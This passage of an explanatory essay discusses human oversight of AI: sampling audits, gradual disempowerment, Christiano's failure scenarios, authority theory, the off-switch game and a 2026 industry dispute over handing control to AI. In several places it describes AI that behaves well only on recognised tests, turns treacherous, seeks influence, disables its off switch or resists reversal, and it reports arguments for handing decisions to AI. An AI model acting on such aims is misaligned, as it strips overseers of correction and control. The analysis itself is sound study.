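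She can't do the same with "keep the factory supplied as cheaply as possible". She would have to define how much stock is enough, how many years "cheaply" covers, and how much the firm should pay to keep a good supplier in business. She would get some of this wrong and find out only when the agent did something she hated. People often discover what they want this way, so they can't write it all down beforehand. AI research has the same problem. A computer can confirm that a new training method raised a model's score on a test, but nobody knows how to write "this model's aims match ours" as a statement that Lean could check.

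Exact checking can still cover parts of a job. The firm could require a proof that its payment software never pays an invoice without a matching delivery note and never pays more than the approved amount. However clever the agent was, it could not get around those two rules, provided that the delivery notes were genuine. Someone would still have to judge whether it had bought the right motors.

### Reading a few orders properly

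For matters of judgement, reviewers do better to examine a random sample closely than to glance at everything. The manager could pick 45 of the 900 orders at random and spend more than ten minutes on each, instead of 32 seconds on every order. She would then be informed about one order in twenty, as in the lower rows of the table. She could also use the sample to measure the agent, by deciding what to order before looking at its choice. Normally she would disagree with about four or five of the 45. If the agent's choices began to match hers only half the time, she would disagree with 22 or 23, and would know by the end of the day that something had changed.

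So a manager with little time can avoid the result in the third row, which comes from using her few informed decisions only to correct single orders and never recording how often the agent is right. If she sees the agent's choice before making her own, automation bias may lead her to agree with it, and the agent will look more accurate than it is. The 45 orders must also be picked at random. If the agent picked them, it could behave well on the orders she will see, much as a system might on a test it recognises.

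Sampling finds common faults but usually misses rare ones. If one order in 10,000 would ruin the firm, the agent places one about every eleven days, and the manager has only a 5% chance of picking it for review. So she has to read all of the largest and least reversible orders, as she did under the old €50,000 rule, and sample the rest.

Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling AI research to test how well people understand their work, instead of testing the product. Independent auditors would choose an experiment or a change to a system, then meet the people responsible for perhaps 90 minutes and ask them to explain how it worked, why they had designed it that way and what had gone wrong. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until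 somebody could.

The number of audits this would take depends on the share of projects that would fail one. If a quarter would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Seventeen audits every three months is a modest burden for a large company, and people who expected to explain their work might read it more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

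As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no AI company has published a commitment to stop work when its staff can't show that they understand it, so nobody knows how well such audits would work. A team might also fully understand its project and still be wrong about it. The auditors would face the same overwhelming amount of material as the researchers. The proposal lets them use AI to prepare, as long as they can defend their conclusions themselves. But if they learned about a project from the model that carried it out, they and the researchers could agree on the same mistake, so they would have to work through at least some of the raw results on their own.

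## Institutions that stop depending on people

People could review every AI decision carefully and still lose influence if institutions no longer needed them. The oven firm pays for training and parental leave partly because good buyers would otherwise go elsewhere, and its directors listen to complaints partly because an angry workforce can stop the production line. If AI did all the work, the directors might keep paying for training and leave out of kindness, but they would lose nothing by stopping.

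### Being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also can't run without people's work, attention and consent, so people get something in return even when nobody is steering. A café sells decent coffee because its customers have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed has protected people more than deliberate steering has, though this protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

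| | What it has needed from people | How the need has protected them | What could replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and the spending that wages pay for | Firms make what people want to buy | AI workers, and spending by firms that AI runs |
| Culture | People to create ideas and pass them on | Ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out with them | AI writers, companions and audiences |
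| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and consent | Rulers invest in their citizens and fear revolt | Taxes on AI profits, automated police and armies |

As AI makes institutions less dependent on people, they face less pressure to serve them. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as making addictive products, AI will pursue that reward more effectively than people did. Eventually people might be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

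In the economy, competition drives the change. Suppose two oven makers each earn a margin of 4%. One hands its management to AI and cuts both its costs and its prices by 3%. If the other matches those prices without cutting its costs, its margin falls to about 1%. A well-aligned AI adviser wouldn't necessarily help, because its honest advice to each firm would be to hand management to AI. Expecting automation has a similar effect. A school-leaver who thinks AI will soon buy all the steel won't spend four years learning to buy steel, so fewer people will be able to compete with the AI when it arrives.

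People might still be well off, living on shares or state payments while they have less and less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, firms run by AI outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing.

Culture has depended on people more directly, because ideas needed people to hold them and pass them on. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids its members to have children, had several thousand members in the 1840s and only two or three by the 2020s. An idea that AI systems write, recommend and discuss among themselves wouldn't need human followers to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an erratic personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it,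 the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so the example shows only that such a pattern can persist.

The closest precedent for a state that stops depending on its people is the rentier state, whose government is funded by oil or other resources and needs little tax from its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably and have little say in government. But comfort without influence is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment, so the corrected example suits their argument better. Norway fits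 the comparison less well, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. The precedent suggests that a government which doesn't need its citizens' money can more easily avoid becoming accountable to them, but not that an already accountable government will soon cease to be accountable.

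Soldiers and police matter at least as much as taxes, because they can refuse orders. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A government with automated forces would have to worry much less about such refusals.

### How weakness spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three systems to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. For example, voters might use the state to protect their place in the economy. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI profits, people can still buy food, but a government that once needed their taxes now decides their income. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

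*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the trouble starts with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The evidence for this is mixed. During the 2020 American election, researchers switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds, and after three months found no significant change in their polarisation. Three months may be too short to reveal effects that build up over a decade, but the experiment is a reason to doubt that culture is so easily captured.

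### What people can measure

Christiano described a different mechanism in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can try many methods and keep those that reduce reported crime, but learning what prevents crime is much harder this way. Some methods that lower the reported figure, such as discouraging victims from complaining, don't prevent any crime. AI would widen this gap because it can try far more strategies than people can.

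At first, people would notice the false successes and choose better measures. As the economy grew more complicated, they would need AI to help them do this too, and they would have to judge its suggestions by yet another measure. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. Their advisers, selected for keeping clients satisfied, become good at persuading them that they have succeeded.

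In Christiano's scenario, people lose influence because AI pursues a poor substitute for what they want, which could happen even while their work was still in demand. This problem and institutions' declining need for people would also reinforce each other, since a government that no longer needed its citizens could make do with satisfaction surveys. The scenario is less convincing where people experience the failure directly. Someone whose house has been burgled four times won't believe figures showing that crime has disappeared. The scenario is more convincing for things people know only through reports, such as the safety of a bank or the effect of a donation abroad.

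The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that do seek influence. Training could produce some of these by accident, and they would behave well at first, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. In one version, generals give an order and nobody carries it out. That would be an active loss of control, but it would happen in a society that had already handed over its institutions for ordinary reasons.

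### Comparing with last year

People could lose control in this way without noticing, because no single event marks the loss. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI that first writes emails, then runs projects, and later supervises departments and supply chains too large for anyone to follow. Each step saves time or money, so nobody has to intend the result. Christiano expects there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and educated observers would reasonably disagree about whether the changes were good.

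Slow change is also hard to detect by comparing each year with the last, which is the most natural check. Suppose that each year people hand over 15% of the matters they still decide. After ten years they decide about 20% of what they decided at the start (0.85^10 ≈ 0.20), yet an observer who reacts only to a yearly fall of more than 20% never reacts. The change even seems to be slowing down, because the yearly loss, as a share of the original total, shrinks from 15 percentage points in the first year to about 3.5 in the tenth.

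An observer who compared each year with the starting point, using the same 20% limit, would react after two years, when the total had fallen by 28%. But this works only if somebody recorded the starting point, because people's memories are a poor record. The ecologist Loren McClenachan studied photographs of tourists in Key West, Florida, with the fish they had caught. The average fish weighed about 20 kilograms in the late 1950s and 2.3 kilograms in 2007, a decline of roughly 4% a year. The price of a fishing trip hadn't fallen, so the customers evidently thought they were still getting what they paid for.

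The 15% figure is invented, and the example assumes that people never get new decisions to make. If they also took on new decisions each year equal to 10% of the original total, the number they make would level off at about 67% of that total (10/0.15). Whether the loss continues therefore depends on who gets the new decisions as well as how fast people give up the old ones.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which one superintelligent system abruptly causes a catastrophe whose effects spread everywhere at once, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms from many AI systems slowly weaken society until a further shock makes it suddenly collapse. In the accumulative case, each system damages only a few parts of society, but damage in one part makes the others more fragile.

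In her example, set in 2040, years of fake news, surveillance, hacking and job losses have left people distrustful and markets unstable. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, and governments that might once have worked together can't organise a recovery. Everybody notices the blackout, but nobody had noticed the loss of the ability to recover from one, and people might blame the disaster on the hackers alone. Under gradual disempowerment, there might not even be a blackout to make people look back at what had changed.

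Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but argues that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic only partly supports her argument, because the same connections helped scientists in several countries develop vaccines within a year. Accumulated harms could make a catastrophe more likely and recovery slower, but she gives less reason to think recovery would be impossible.

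### Votes, property and laws

The most obvious objection is that people would keep their votes, their property and the power to make laws. If they disliked what AI was doing to their society, they could elect a government that restricted it. Pensioners, for example, keep their influence without working. In Britain, no party that wants to win an election ignores them, and the state pension has normally risen each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest.

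Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but have less influence, as politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. People would keep formal authority but lose much of their real authority. Pensioners receive state support without working, but they are a special case because the workers who pay for their pensions hope to collect one themselves. A country in which nearly everyone lived on state payments would have few such workers. Still, people don't lose their rights just because they stop being useful. Someone would also have to gain by ignoring voters and be able to do so safely, so automated police and armies matter more to the argument than automated offices.

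Owning property protects people's power less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who kept their estates through the industrial revolution but still lost power to factory owners. That took several generations, though, and the aristocrats lived comfortably throughout. The comparison also suggests that power could pass to the people who own the AI, and so stay with humans. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the owners couldn't supervise so much AI work either, and would let AI make decisions in order to stay competitive. If that is wrong, most people might lose their influence without humanity as a whole losing it.

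Critics can also object that institutions never served people very well. Planters in the American South before 1865 depended entirely on the work of enslaved people, who got no wages or votes. So being needed doesn't protect people unless they can also refuse. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi treats refusal as central to people's leverage, which he says comes from strikes, rebellions, votes and the possibility that they won't be around to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that dependence on people has limited how badly institutions could treat them, since even a dictator needs guards. That is plausible even if institutions were never fair, though the limit has sometimes allowed terrible treatment.

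Earlier automation didn't end people's influence. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, but the farmers' grandchildren found other work and kept their votes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the thinking, while AI might do both the old jobs and the new ones. They also give a model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete, so good wages now would be weak evidence about later wages. People can still do some things that AI can't, such as choosing research questions, and as long as that is true, the history of automation counts against their argument.

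Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also criticizes gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse, and for showing societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks conflict over AI could redirect or reverse the trend before AI does much damage. He is right that people who lose their jobs will notice, and will probably fight back. But Christiano does expect popular movements for reform. He thinks most of them would be badly directed, and that any country that really slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

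The main disagreement is about whether resistance to AI would succeed. English textile workers began smashing machines in 1811, and the government sent soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Later generations of workers won shorter hours and safer factories, often by striking, which worked because employers needed them. If that pattern holds, people can resist AI most effectively while their work is still needed, and if they wait until the harm is obvious, they may no longer be able to stop it.

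Once institutions depend on AI, reversing course could be very hard. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with power grids, which nobody can switch off without enormous damage, and expect people to lose the skills they would need to take over again. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. AIs would be doing almost everything in that world, and they would not want people to undo the change.

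But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that dependence needn't lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment is permanent only if there is no realistic way to restore people's influence. City dwellers depend completely on their water supply, but they keep control of it because they can replace the people who run it with others who know how. They could lose that control if there were nobody left to hire.

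### Labour's share of income

Most people get their economic influence from their wages, so one possible indicator is the share of national income that goes to workers. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of American gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reported that the share was 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025. It therefore fell 6.6 percentage points in 45 years and another 1.8 in the following year, about twelve times the earlier average pace.

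We can't tell from the figure alone whether AI caused the sudden drop. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the blogger econjared explains that the percentage change in labour's share is roughly the growth in pay per hour, minus inflation, minus productivity growth. If pay and prices both rise by 3% while AI raises productivity by 2%, the share falls by about 2%, for example from 51% to 50%. It falls by the same amount if pay still rises by 3% and productivity doesn't change, but an oil shock pushes inflation up to 5%. Oil did push prices up in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that pay was flat or slightly down after inflation, and that the economist Gregory Daco thought the productivity gains behind the falling share largely predated the AI boom.

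The decline also began long before today's AI. In a separate official series, which covers businesses outside farming, workers' share was 66.2% in late 1960 and had mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Most of the fall therefore happened before chatbots could do office work. Economists disagree about the reasons. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record their income. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, found that the dramatic fall many people expect from AI hadn't happened yet in figures up to early 2026. The two later quarters were worse, but two quarters are too few to settle the question. Comparing industries that adopted AI early with similar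 ones that didn't would be more informative.

Shareholders also don't receive all the income that goes to someone other than workers. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) compares the first quarters of 2015 and 2026. Wages and salaries grew by 68%, taxes on production and imports by 87%, and rental income, which includes the estimated value to homeowners of living in their own homes, by 92%. Dividends and interest grew by 52%, while the profits that companies kept grew by 168%. Long finds this reassuring because companies can invest what they keep. It is less reassuring about influence, because the company decides how to invest the money and the shareholders still own the result.

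Even a perfect measure of workers' income would not capture much of the influence people could lose. The purchasing manager who signs 900 orders a day, for example, still gets her full salary. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams won business with work that reflected the AI's values more than the person's, influence would shift from people to AI even though every team still had a person on the payroll.

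Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the amount of money it spends without supervision, and its share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital. Researchers could also track how much of the most popular cultural material people still create, how complicated laws have become, and how courts and police forces use AI. Governments could record all of these now, so that observers in 2036 can compare that year with 2026 and not only with 2035.

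Christiano's warning about easily measured goals applies to these indicators too. If regulators counted human decisions, firms could hire people just to sign off on them. The count would be more useful if it included only decisions that someone had the time and information to refuse. Researchers could also test people's influence by tracking how institutions respond when people change their minds, for example by timing how long a government department takes to change its policies after voters elect a party that promised something different. If that delay grew from six months to three years, voters would have lost influence even if turnout, wages and satisfaction with the government had all gone up.

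## Who should have the last word

Measuring how quickly a government responds to voters makes sense only if voters ought to get their way. If an AI system governed better than elected politicians, some people would say it should have the last word instead of voters. Whether they would be right depends partly on what they mean by authority.

### Obedience, belief and the right to rule

An armed robber has authority over a cashier only in the sense that she does what he says. A good weather forecaster has a different kind of authority, because people have reason to believe her, though she can't order them to act on her forecasts. A court claims a right to rule, which means that people ought to follow its judgment even when they think the judge made a mistake. This moral right differs from formal authority, since a constitution can make a dictator's orders lawful without making it right for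 him to give them.

Knowledge and command often belong to different people. A ship entering a harbour usually takes on a pilot who knows the channel far better than the captain, but in most waters the captain stays in command and may overrule the pilot. In the Panama Canal, the pilot takes control of the ship's movements for the trip because the canal's rules require it and shipowners accept those rules, not because canal pilots know more than harbour pilots.

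Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that AI agents shift power to whoever sets their aims and permissions, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber's version of the distinction between formal and real authority. In the oven firm, that might be a technician who can change the purchasing agent's €50,000 limit in a settings menu. Shariff reasons by analogy and hasn't yet tested the proposed method for measuring the gap between written and actual authority, but it is still worth asking who configured the AI when somebody says that "the AI decides".

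The right to give orders depends on a relationship. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) note in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that a boss may give orders to an employee, but not the reverse. An employee doesn't acquire the right by becoming cleverer than her boss. The paper also points out that the company providing an AI system shapes how it interacts with its users. Anyone who takes orders from an AI is therefore partly taking them from that company.

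### Raz's case for obeying

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority should serve the people who live under it. On his account, a party normally has authority over a person if she would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by treating its directives as binding than by working things out for herself.

The directives have to be binding because people lose much of the benefit if they treat them as one more opinion to weigh. Suppose the purchasing manager picks the better of two steel offers 70% of the time, the agent picks it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 34% of the choices, and the agent is right in about four-fifths of those cases. If the manager always follows the agent, the firm gets 90% of the choices right. If she overrules it in a random half of their disagreements, the firm gets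 only 80% right.

Raz thought authority varies by person and subject. A government agency might have authority over most people about which medicines are safe, but not over an expert pharmacologist who knows more than the agency. The purchasing agent might have authority over the choice of steel, but not over whether the firm should make ovens. This limit would protect people less against a superintelligence, which seems to pass Raz's test for authority on nearly every subject.

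The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Raz. The blogger argues that AI could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to handle decisions that people would be too slow to make. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most high-stakes decisions, but only if there were strong evidence that the AI systems had no hidden aims. The systems would also need stable preferences that still changed in response to good arguments, an aptitude for moral philosophy, and a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company.

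Bentham's Bulldog compares giving AI power with representative democracy, in which voters also hand power to others. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election, whereas Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to eventually control the legal system. People who later regretted the handover would have to ask those systems to reverse it.

### Expert and boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund rejected the idea that knowing best gives someone the right to rule, which he called the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, and he may be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to make him eat it.

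Estlund held that a right to rule needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, especially on moral questions, so rule by experts fails this test. They could disagree at least as much about an AI system that one company trained by methods nobody fully understands. The objection does not apply to expert advice. A parliament can ask an AI system how to stop an epidemic and adopt its whole plan, and the parliament will still have made the decision. But if its members can't evaluate the plan, they have given up most of the real power even though they keep the right to decide.

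Raz limits his test to cases where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself. A matchmaking system might pick better husbands than women pick for themselves, but most people would rather choose their own spouse and risk a mistake. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, an essay against benevolent rule by AI, Zhou (2026) mentions a friend who asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of the video game *Pokémon Blue*. After a couple of days of prompting, the friend had a world record in a game he had never run. That was a success if he only wanted the fastest run, but it did very little to make him good at the game.

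In politics, it is much less clear how far the exception reaches. Few people care whether their fellow citizens worked out the dose of a vaccine, but many would care if a machine decided whether their country went to war, even if it decided well, because they think a people should settle that question for itself. The exception is weakest in emergencies, when a bad decision could kill the people who made it.

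Another objection is based on political equality. Until 1950, many British graduates had a second vote, for a member of parliament who represented their university. Parliament abolished these seats on the principle of one person, one vote, without first having to show that graduates voted badly. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny similarly argued that people can object to standing below someone else in a hierarchy, regardless of whether it harms them. Rule by AI would avoid this objection only if everyone stood equally far below the machine and nobody had special influence over its aims, but Shariff's technician does have such influence.

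Even someone who rejects all these objections has to find out whether an AI system decides better. Patients can judge a doctor by her licence, her results and what other doctors say about her. The oven firm can compare the agent's prices with last year's. A recommendation is much harder to judge if its effects will take fifty years to appear, or if it depends on how much the interests of future people should count. If a superintelligence recommended something that seemed monstrous, people couldn't easily tell whether it had made a moral discovery or its training was faulty.

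Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI system is better at philosophy than the best people. But philosophers disagree about most of the important questions, so they may favor arguments that resemble their own. People also couldn't infer much about how a system would write a constitution from its success at running a company. Raz's argument is therefore most useful in fields where people can check the results, which is also where they least need to trust the system.

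### The off-switch game

A machine might or might not have a reason to let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a simple model. A robot is considering an action but isn't certain of its value to a person. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Its only aim is to do what is best for the person.

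Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows which case it is and never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot should ask, because she would switch it off only if the action were bad.

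If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting immediately is worth 8.5 and asking a person who never makes mistakes is worth 9.5. Asking is still better than the next best option, but by 1 point instead of 6. If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, asking is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45, slightly less than acting immediately.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting immediately | Asking someone who never errs | Asking someone who errs 10% of the time |
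|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

Asking helps when the person stops a bad action and hurts when she stops a good one. As the robot becomes more confident that its actions are good, it expects her to stop fewer bad ones, but her mistakes still block good ones at the same rate. With these payoffs and a 10% error rate, the robot does better by acting without asking once its confidence passes 18/19, or about 94.7%. If her error rate is only 1%, the threshold rises to about 99.5%.

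Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a robot whose uncertainty about an action's value follows a bell curve. The advantage of asking a person over the next best option is σ²*R* − |μ|*C*, where μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value and σ² is the variance of that estimate. *C* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and *R* measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value to her rises. A robot that is certain has a σ² of zero, so it gains nothing by asking and loses something whenever she might overrule it. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to nursery school and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

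*R* can also be zero because of how the person decides. If the purchasing manager signs every order, asking her is worth the same as acting without her, which is −2 in the first example. Someone who switched the robot off at random would be no better, because the robot would learn nothing about the action from her choice.

The model assumes that the person knows more than the robot about the value of the robot's action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by restating the model as a game in which she knows that value and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The assumption fits a robot deciding which of two coats she would like, but it fits a superintelligence less well, because she might know what she wants and still have no idea whether a plan would achieve it.

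The assumption that the robot cares what the human wants is even more important. If the purchasing agent values a cheap order at 10 whatever it does to the firm, it gets 10 by placing the order and only 6 on average by asking a manager who would stop it four times in ten. Uncertainty about what she wants makes no difference to an agent that doesn't care. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-meaning robot might have a reason to disable the switch if it could learn about her preferences in some other way. It could then learn them first and decide for itself whether to act.

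The robot's confidence can also be mistaken. Suppose it estimates that 95% of its proposals are good when only 90% are. Acting alone is then worth 7 per proposal, while asking the person who errs 10% of the time is worth 7.9. The robot calculates that leaving her out gains 0.05 per proposal, but it actually loses 0.9. This is a good reason to require machines to ask even when they calculate that they needn't. Training a system to follow a rule of accepting correction would do that, but we would again have to find out whether the training had worked.

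### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026, people in the AI industry were arguing about whether humanity should ever give up the last word. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people accepted this future because they thought it was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

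In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) described a conversation with someone building AI at a large company. He expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently, which he didn't want but preferred to everybody dying. Teslo mainly objected that people in such a world would be comfortable but would no longer choose the direction of their civilisation, which Bales called disenfranchisement. She couldn't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to live that way. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she also argued that a permanent transfer would bind later generations, and that people who had given up oversight could never know whether the system would stay benevolent.

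Bentham's Bulldog had already answered a worry like Teslo's. The essay argues that a future under human control might give vast numbers of conscious AI systems no say, that people could keep control of the resources near Earth, and that good decisions may matter more than who makes them. Keeping control of nearby resources would meet part of Teslo's objection, but people would need some way to enforce that arrangement against the AI systems to which they had just given everything else.

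It is hard to know how many people in the industry favour a handover. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community favours one, but this is one person's impression, and Teslo wrote that she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions. She also listed earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in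 charge even if they decided worse, which is close to Raz's exception. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security. In his view, the Axios report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by the report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei hadn't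 addressed his earlier remarks.

Critics disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Williams thought it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposes a handover, found in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements.

Amodei's distinction works well for driving. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, and voters can still change the traffic laws. It works less well when one system performs very many tasks. If an AI system decided two million benefit claims a year, each decision would be a task, and parliament would still write the rules. But rules are often unclear, and the system's interpretations would become the policy for everyone who claimed. To keep such work from turning into government,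 somebody would have to review those interpretations and be able to change them.

Other executives defended human control in broader terms. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic. Amodei complained that rivals used phrases about human control without changing what they built. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed. Amodei's criticism has some force, since all these companies, including Anthropic, are building systems that do more and more work without people.

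The executives' stated positions are closer together than the dispute suggests. None of them publicly supports AI rule, and all of them expect AI to make many decisions. They lack a detailed account of how people would keep the last word over systems far more capable than humans. Mowshowitz wrote that every plan he knew of, apart from not building superintelligence, led to a handover or something worse. He discussed a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI monitoring to keep people in control and to keep trustworthy systems ahead of untrustworthy ones. Barak said this would require limiting the pace of progress, and that he doesn't know a good way to do that.

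The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposed in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a citizens' assembly should decide how fast frontier AI advances. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. This would answer Teslo's question about consent better than a decision by a few executives would. But without a government behind it, the assembly would have no way to make a company obey, though it would have a claim to be believed and perhaps a right to rule.

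Hinton has put his hope in AI's character rather than people's power over it. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than they were. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton's proposal addresses the possibility that control will fail, but nobody yet knows how to carry it out. It would also leave people permanently dependent on AI, as young children are on a parent.

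### If the machine has moral standing

In *A New Control Problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm asked whether control over an AI system would always be good in itself, while nearly everyone else in this dispute asks what would be good for people. He pointed out that writers such as Bostrom and Russell treat more control as better, although people don't think this way about control in general. They consider self-control a virtue, for example, but think it's wrong to want complete control over another person.

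Nyholm argued that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want full control over it. Part of the problem is symbolic, because such control represents one person dominating another, even if the robot feels nothing. If the robot had moral standing, meaning that its interests mattered for its own sake, the wrong would be more than symbolic. But when an AI system works more like an extension of its user, controlling it might be a form of self-control and straightforwardly good.

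The symbolic worry hardly arises for the purchasing agent, which has no face or friends and which nobody at the oven firm thinks of as a colleague. But a human appearance is poor evidence of whether a system has interests. A warehouse program might have interests even if a smiling robot doesn't, and there is no agreed test for whether either one does.

Giving an AI system moral standing wouldn't rule out all control over it. Governments quarantine people with dangerous infections who have done nothing wrong, because nobody can yet tell whether they will harm others. The same reasoning could justify restraining an AI system whose aims nobody can verify. But a quarantine should be no stricter than necessary and should end when the danger does, so permanent control for the owner's convenience would need a different justification.

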